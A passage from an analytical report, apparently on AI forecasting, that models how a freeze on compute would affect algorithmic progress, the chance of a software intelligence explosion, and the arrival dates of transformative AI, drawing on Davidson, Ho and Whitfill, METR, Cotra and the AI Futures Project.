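|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | None |

Davidson thinks AI research is somewhere in the lower two rows. The estimates from manufacturing come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. AI researchers could also stop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones, or turn to methods that need few experiments. Davidson's judgement, which is not based on a measurement, is that a maximum speed-up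 below 10× is implausible even for unlimited superhuman labour.

Davidson also replies that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips, and that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. This weakens the case for a fixed ceiling, though an r estimated from physical compute already includes the benefit. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that the compute needed for those doesn't fall. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these large experiments over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress didn't slow.

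The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Davidson put the chance of gaining five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%, and Ho put the chance of a similar event at 15%. In practice, they disagree about how long a burst of progress could last before experiments limited it.

### Limits on dividing the work

Even if they can run enough experiments, a million researchers may not make a million times as much progress as one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models don't account for this. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm, whereas two factories with the same design make twice as many robots as one. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful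 tasks and combine the results.

The standard models allow for some duplication, but they still let research go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell adds a ceiling that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing and coordinating research. Effective research input is whichever is smaller, the raw input or the amount these tools can put to use. The outcome then depends on how fast the tools improve:

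- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual threshold for r still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than inputs but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but no longer sufficient. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies tend to have the same blind spots, and some steps have to wait for others, especially the steps within a training run.

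In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential. In the example with r at 2, the fifth doubling took 1.5 months, but long training runs take three to four months. A lab that had to finish such a run before it could use better AI researchers would fall behind that schedule within a year or so. While it waited, it could still improve its tools and make its existing models cheaper to run.

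AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making models run faster, and less in the search for new architectures. They call the likely result a growth spurt. If AI makes one component of training far more efficient, the others soon use most of the resources. Some components, such as chip code, also have little room left to improve.

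### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's objections

METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled has made the question more urgent. Cotra uses this finding to estimate how much AI is multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers. The doubling implies that efficiency is improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a lab needs the square of that speed-up in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes even more labour. Cotra estimates about 10×, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12×.

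A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this uplift by hiring any number of people. In Trammell's terms, thinking faster avoids some of the problems of dividing up the work.

Cotra then considers the possibility that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. In response to the same evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

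Compounding is the weak step for a flat-compute projection. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so even a correct extrapolation would describe a lab with growing compute. The calculation also depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight is one-third instead of one-half, the implied increase in labour is the cube of the speed-up instead of its square, or 8 to 27 times as much labour. Accounting for growth in experiment compute, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of the speed-up, would reduce all these figures.

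Davidson takes METR's results as a moderate reason to expect an explosion. They suggest that each gain in capability adds much more research labour than he had thought, but give only slight evidence on whether labour can sustain progress without extra compute. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR found no clear bottlenecks over the next 12 months. However, that finding applies to a company that keeps buying chips, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

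Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very rapid progress but argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's reasons are that real research is harder than the benchmarks AI does well on, that large improvements in AI's scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. Naam also saw no signs of acceleration, but METR reported an acceleration less than six weeks later, which weakens that objection. The argument about resources still stands and is the most relevant to a compute freeze.

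Naam cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues for the strength of the loop, but their own calibration gives a smaller shortfall. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. Cotra's tenfold uplift works out to roughly 8% per point if it built up over a year in which Anthropic's models gained around 30 points. The most bullish reading of METR's data is thus compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, although the 15% threshold depends on inputs as uncertain as those behind r.

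### What AI researchers would add after a freeze

The equation for a freeze shows how much the disagreement about r matters. Suppose all compute stays flat for five years and AI takes over the research. AI supplies ten times as much labour from the first day, and that labour then grows in proportion to efficiency. Labour has a weight of 0.33. These figures are new and use Ho and Whitfill's estimates as inputs.

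| Efficiency gain a year before the freeze | r | Five-year gain with a fixed human staff | With AI researchers | On the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 0.39 | 2.1× | 3× | 9.5× |
| 3× | 0.95 | 6.2× | 23× | 243× |
| 10× | 2.0 | 46× | 16,000× | 100,000× |

In the middle row, AI researchers raise the five-year gain from 33% to 57% of the old trend on a log scale. Giving labour a weight of one-half, as Cotra does, would raise that gain from 23× to 73×. The first and last rows differ enormously because a higher rate both speeds up early progress and makes ideas run out more slowly. The last row is probably too high for a real freeze, since it assumes every gain in Ho's 10× would continue without larger training runs. Running ten times as much AI labour also takes inference compute, which would have to come out of the lab's fixed total.

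After the correction for compute, r is below the threshold in every row, so the yearly percentage gain eventually falls in all of them. But progress in the last row still comes close to the old trend for five years, so progress at flat compute won't necessarily be slow even if there is no explosion.

### Observations that would separate the sides

METR's evidence can't distinguish strong bottlenecks from weak ones, because a tenfold rise in labour speeds up research by 2.4× to 3.2× across the whole range of σ in the table above. The range widens to 4.9× to 32× for a thousandfold rise, so the predictions diverge if AI labour keeps growing while a lab's experiment compute stays fixed. Research output should then level off at several times its earlier pace if bottlenecks are strong, but rise with each better generation of AI researchers if they are weak.

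A large lab is unlikely to hold all its experimental compute constant to find out, but it could do so for one team while giving that team each new model. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. The results would be most informative if the lab measured efficiency at a fixed training scale, as Davidson recommends. To test how far research can be divided, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small GPT-2-style model more efficiently in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

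Labs could settle part of the dispute from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of their technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and inference. There is no public data on the share spent on inference for research, so outsiders can't tell how much AI labour a lab already uses, and therefore can't calculate r for a period when AI does a large part of the work.

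Small experiments are not enough to show whether new methods work at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill concede that testing this takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

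## How the arrival date of transformative AI shifts

Forecasters turn a rate of AI progress into an arrival date in three steps. They estimate how much effective compute it would take to train transformative AI, usually defined as AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution. They project how effective compute will grow. The arrival date is the point where the growth path crosses the requirement. If growth rates are constant,

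years to arrival = log(gap) ÷ (log(yearly growth in training compute) + log(yearly growth in efficiency))

where the gap is the required effective compute divided by what is available today. Holding compute flat removes the first term from the denominator. The date then depends on the size of the gap and on how much of the quoted efficiency gain still reaches the frontier.

### What the main models assume about algorithms

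Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the training compute needed for transformative AI from the compute it would take to train a human brain. Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute and got a median date of 2050. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE set the compute requirement the same way but added the effect of AI automating research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which traces this history, the Full Takeoff Model originally gave a date of 2040. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. GATE's median settings give 2034.

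Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from a scaling law instead of from the brain. The lower a language model's loss, the more of its text a judge has to read before telling it apart from an expert's. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model could presumably write papers as well as a scientist, which Epoch AI treats as a strong candidate for a transformative ability. The Chinchilla formula gives the compute needed to reach a loss that low. Other ways to automate research may take less compute than imitating human text so closely, so Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound and scales it down, turning a requirement of 10³² FLOP into 10³⁰.

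This model treats algorithmic progress as a separate trend. It starts from the rate at which the compute needed for a given performance fell in computer vision, which is a catch-up rate, and adjusts it for other kinds of AI using an internal poll. At the median values in the published equations, efficiency improves about 2.3× a year, up to a total gain of roughly five orders of magnitude. The median arrival date is 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084.

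The equations don't make algorithmic progress depend on compute, so a compute freeze would leave the algorithmic trend unchanged. At the median rate, algorithms alone would close a gap of three orders of magnitude in about eight years. In about a fifth of the simulations, they would never close it because the ceiling on algorithmic progress is below three orders of magnitude.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses how long a METR time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, then extrapolates the horizon trend to estimate the effective compute required. After that point, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Labour and experiment compute both contribute to better software, so a freeze on all research compute would slow algorithmic progress as well as stop the growth of training runs. In replacing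 an earlier version of the model, the forecasters made two changes that were much milder than a freeze. Lowering their projections for compute and staff delayed the forecast date of full coding automation by about a year, and counting experiment compute as an input added about another year.

All these models combine training compute with a single measure of software efficiency, so none of them separates catch-up gains from frontier gains. Calibrating to time horizons, as the AI Futures Project does, only partly solves this problem. Writing for Forethought, Ord also notes that models in which AI improves its own efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", which produces more AI labour but not more intelligent AI. He considers these models something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making models smarter.

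### How much a slowdown in compute delays progress

Whitfill and colleagues give the clearest published estimates of delay, using the growth model in which time horizon depends on compute. They took OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030 and assumed that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute stays near its historical trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

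With training compute held flat and catch-up gains excluded, AI that succeeds at one-month tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows to seven years for 80% reliability on the same tasks, and shrinks to about two years for 50% reliability on one-week tasks.

Harder milestones slip more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows:

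delay = doublings left when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

Raising the target horizon from a week to a month adds about two doublings and increases the delay from two years to four. Each doubling therefore adds about a year of delay, which implies that the doubling time rises from seven months to roughly a year and a half. A higher reliability threshold also lengthens the delay, because an AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, leaving more doublings to complete when the slowdown begins.

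The delays would be longer if extra compute had less effect on time horizon at larger scales. The data on Llama and Qwen models gave some sign of this. When Whitfill and colleagues used a curve that flattens, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend behind these forecasts, so the dates are probably too late. The delays may also be too long, because fewer doublings remain if AI gets further before compute growth slows. But OpenAI's projected slowdown is much milder than a freeze, since its compute keeps growing throughout.

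### Closing a gap of three orders of magnitude

Nobody knows how large the remaining gap is, but three orders of magnitude serves as an illustration. With the slope of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a thousandfold rise in effective compute makes time horizons 23 times as long. An AI that can do one-day tasks would then be able to do tasks that take about one working month.

Suppose training compute has been growing 4.5× a year, between the 4× in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and the 5× in Epoch AI's latest figures. With efficiency growing 3× a year, effective compute grows 13.5× a year and closes the gap in 2.7 years. *From AGI to ASI* uses a more conservative 10× a year for effective compute, which closes the gap in three years.

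The table below compares this with several kinds of freeze. The calculations are new, but the efficiency rates come from earlier evidence. The 1.57× rate is Patel and Han's for data and model recipes. The 1.9× rate adds a further gain every six years, like the one from reasoning training, with inference compute fixed. The 1.3× rate is Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms alone. Each date assumes a start in December 2026.

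| Case | Efficiency gain a year | Surviving share | Years to close the gap | Arrival | Doubling time of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.5× a year | 3× | 100% | 2.7 | 2029 | 7 months |
| Flat compute, full quoted rate | 3× | 100% | 6.3 | 2033 | 17 months |
| Flat compute, with occasional large discoveries | 1.9× | 59% | 11 | 2037 | 2.4 years |
| Flat compute, data and recipes | 1.57× | 41% | 15 | 2042 | 3.4 years |
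| Flat compute, learning algorithms only | 1.3× | 24% | 26 | 2053 | 5.8 years |
| All research compute flat, fixed human staff | 2.1× in the first year, then falling | Falling | About 1,200 | No meaningful date | 3.4 years, then 17 years |

Holding training compute flat delays transformative AI by 3.6 years if efficiency keeps improving at the full quoted rate of 3×. Reducing that rate to 1.3× adds another 20 years. A forecaster who removes compute growth but doesn't lower the efficiency rate could therefore miss most of the delay.

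The first five rows assume steady efficiency gains, which in the growth model require experiment compute to keep growing. In the last row, experiment compute is held flat along with training compute. The time horizon then doubles once in the first three and a half years and takes another 17 years to double again. The figure of 1,200 years means that, in this model, a fixed human staff with fixed compute doesn't reach transformative AI within any period worth planning for. It isn't a forecast, because no equation fitted to a few years of data can be trusted over that long a period.

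Hiring is not a realistic way to close the gap in this case. If labour has a weight of 0.33 and staff grows 1.6× a year, the equation gives 34 years, but a lab that began with 5,000 people would by then employ more than 40 billion. Faster progress before the freeze would help much more. If efficiency had been growing 10× a year, with correspondingly higher returns to research, a fixed human staff would close the gap in 27 years.

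Large discoveries also matter more when ordinary progress is slow. A single method that made frontier training ten times more efficient would bring the arrival date forward by about two years if efficiency is growing 3× a year, but by almost nine if it is growing 1.3×. The dates in the slow rows are especially uncertain because they depend on whether somebody makes one or two such discoveries.

### Updating the time-horizon baseline

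The seven-month doubling time in the first row matches the long-run trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure. The match isn't an independent check, because Whitfill and colleagues based their similar estimate of efficiency growth on the same trend and slope.

METR's newer results show time horizons doubling about every three and a half months. The projection can incorporate this in two simple ways, which have different implications for a freeze.

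One possibility is that time horizon now responds about twice as strongly to effective compute. That would raise the slope from 0.454 to about 0.91 and halve every doubling time in the first five rows. Going from one-day to one-month tasks on flat compute would take about three years at 3× a year and 13 years at 1.3×. Compute growth would still matter just as much in relative terms.

Alternatively, the slope may be unchanged and effective compute may be growing much faster, by about 190× a year. If training compute accounts for 4.5× of that, efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of about 42. If efficiency kept growing at that rate during a freeze, the gap of three orders of magnitude would close in less than two years. But some of that growth probably comes from more reinforcement learning and inference, which a strict freeze would hold flat.

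Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, thought in December 2025 that labs had sped up the trend by rapidly scaling reinforcement learning. He expected growth to return towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning used most of the training compute. Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against an early return to the old trend, though the company's compute was still growing.

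The time horizon trend is more reliable than any one model's position on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

Any error in the starting horizon changes the projected size of the gap. When Cotra (2026) revised a January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. At the slope of 0.454, that interval spans 2.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, almost as much as the whole gap in the table. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its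 existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Equal multiples of time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the slope of 0.454 partly reflects the easier progress through that range, it is too high for longer tasks, and the doubling times in the table are too short.

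### How automated research changes the dates

The table leaves out further growth in AI research labour. Under the mildest freeze, where only the largest training run stops growing, every flat-compute waiting time is halved if AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains and keeps it doubled. With initial gains of 3× a year, closing the gap then takes 3.1 years instead of 6.3, close to the 2.7 years with growing compute. With initial gains of 1.3× a year, it still takes 13 years.

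A freeze on all research compute gives a much wider range. The next table, also a new calculation, shows the years needed to close a gap of three orders of magnitude. It keeps the earlier assumptions that AI researchers supply ten times as much labour from the first day and that their labour then grows in proportion to efficiency.

| Efficiency gain a year before the freeze | Fixed human staff | AI researchers, labour weight 0.33 | AI researchers, labour weight 0.5 |
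|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | About 1,200 | About 85 | 23 |
| 10× | 27 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With the higher rate and AI researchers, the gap closes at least as quickly on frozen compute as it did in the original baseline. With the lower rate, AI researchers greatly shorten the wait, but it still lasts decades. The most favourable cells are probably too optimistic, because they assume that the full tenfold rate continues after compute is frozen and that AI labour takes no compute away from experiments.

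Tadepalli has estimated how likely a self-sustaining acceleration is when both compute and human labour are fixed. In this model, the acceleration requires AI to improve quickly in two ways. It must become able to perform a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks still done by people will hold up progress. It must also produce more research per unit of inference compute, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks.

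Tadepalli simulated many combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% produced an acceleration. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. An acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

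The 49% is too high an estimate for a complete freeze, because the model leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute. Even so, a forecaster who lowers the efficiency rate to remove catch-up gains should usually also lower the chance of a software intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures model gives a similarly divided result by a different method. Its forecasters asked what would happen after AI had taken over all research if only research taste kept improving, with no extra compute or better coding. With median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations each doubling took less time than the last.

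### The forecasts of November 2026

The most prominent recent forecasts assume, explicitly or through the trends they extend, that labs will keep adding compute. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than the best human research team in the world working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

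METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7× as fast. In even the most aggressive version of their previous forecast, the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was less than 4%.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
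| Extending the speed-up that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The first four extend trends from a period when the labs were adding compute, and the fifth uses a model in which compute keeps rising, so a freeze would undermine all of them to some extent. They also share much of their evidence. METR said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

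The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has made rapid progress by searching persistently and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks AI research suits this approach even better, because labs mainly want methods that work and can check a method by trying it. If training compute is frozen, however, checking is the hard part, because a new training method may need a large run before anyone knows whether it helps, whereas a computer can verify a proof with little compute.

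His evidence from inside the labs also involves growing compute. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The strictest version of flat compute would rule out such a large rise in inference unless the lab took compute from other work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave this date in a discussion with Kokotajlo, recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two differ mainly over whether AI can use a fixed pool of compute to improve itself by many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

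Their dispute therefore bears more directly on flat compute than most arguments over dates do. If Kokotajlo is right about the feedback loop, freezing compute after AI has automated research might delay superintelligence only slightly. If Erdil is right, a freeze would make his date considerably later, because most of the progress before 2040 presumably has to come from ordinary research and more compute.

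Surveys give even later dates, though these depend heavily on the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report recommends that forecasts state how the date would change under different conditions. The work by Whitfill and colleagues is still one of the few that do this for compute.

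### Which inputs move the date most

If AI doesn't speed up research much further, the size of the gap may be even more uncertain than the surviving share. Kokotajlo has asked whether full coding automation requires an 80%-reliability time horizon of one month or 100 years. At a slope of 0.454, the two differ by 6.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute. That difference would add six years to the forecast if training compute keeps growing. With training compute flat, it would add 14 years if effective compute grows 3× a year, or 60 years if it grows 1.3× a year. The range would be smaller if horizons grow faster relative to effective compute as they lengthen, which the AI Futures forecasters consider likely.

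Benchmarks may also make the gap look too small. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If real-world horizons respond to compute at the same rate as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold shortfall adds 3.3 orders of magnitude to the gap. A projection of 6.3 years at flat compute becomes 13 years, and one of 26 years becomes 56.

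Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a one-month benchmark horizon would be enough for transformative AI. It doesn't show how large the correction should be, because messy company work and METR's self-contained tasks differ in more than length. Transformative AI also might not need to be equally good at every kind of work if it can do enough of the research that leads to better AI.

The surviving share has a smaller direct effect. Varying it from 24% to 100% changes the waiting time by a factor of about four, whatever the gap. But the same evidence also affects the forecast through automation. With research compute fully frozen, raising the earlier efficiency rate from 3× to 10× a year shortened the wait by a factor of roughly 25 to 45. Adding AI researchers shortened it by a factor of 10 to 50, depending on the rate and on how well labour can replace experiments.

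For a forecaster who expects only gradual help from AI, the requirement for transformative AI matters most, followed by how much efficiency growth survives the freeze. The size of the gap matters less for someone who expects labs to automate research soon, provided efficiency is improving fast enough for AI researchers to sustain the pace. With efficiency growing 10× a year before the freeze and labour weighted at 0.33, widening the gap from three to six orders of magnitude raises the wait from 2.7 years to about 11. At 3× a year, the same change raises it from 85 years to more than 10,000.
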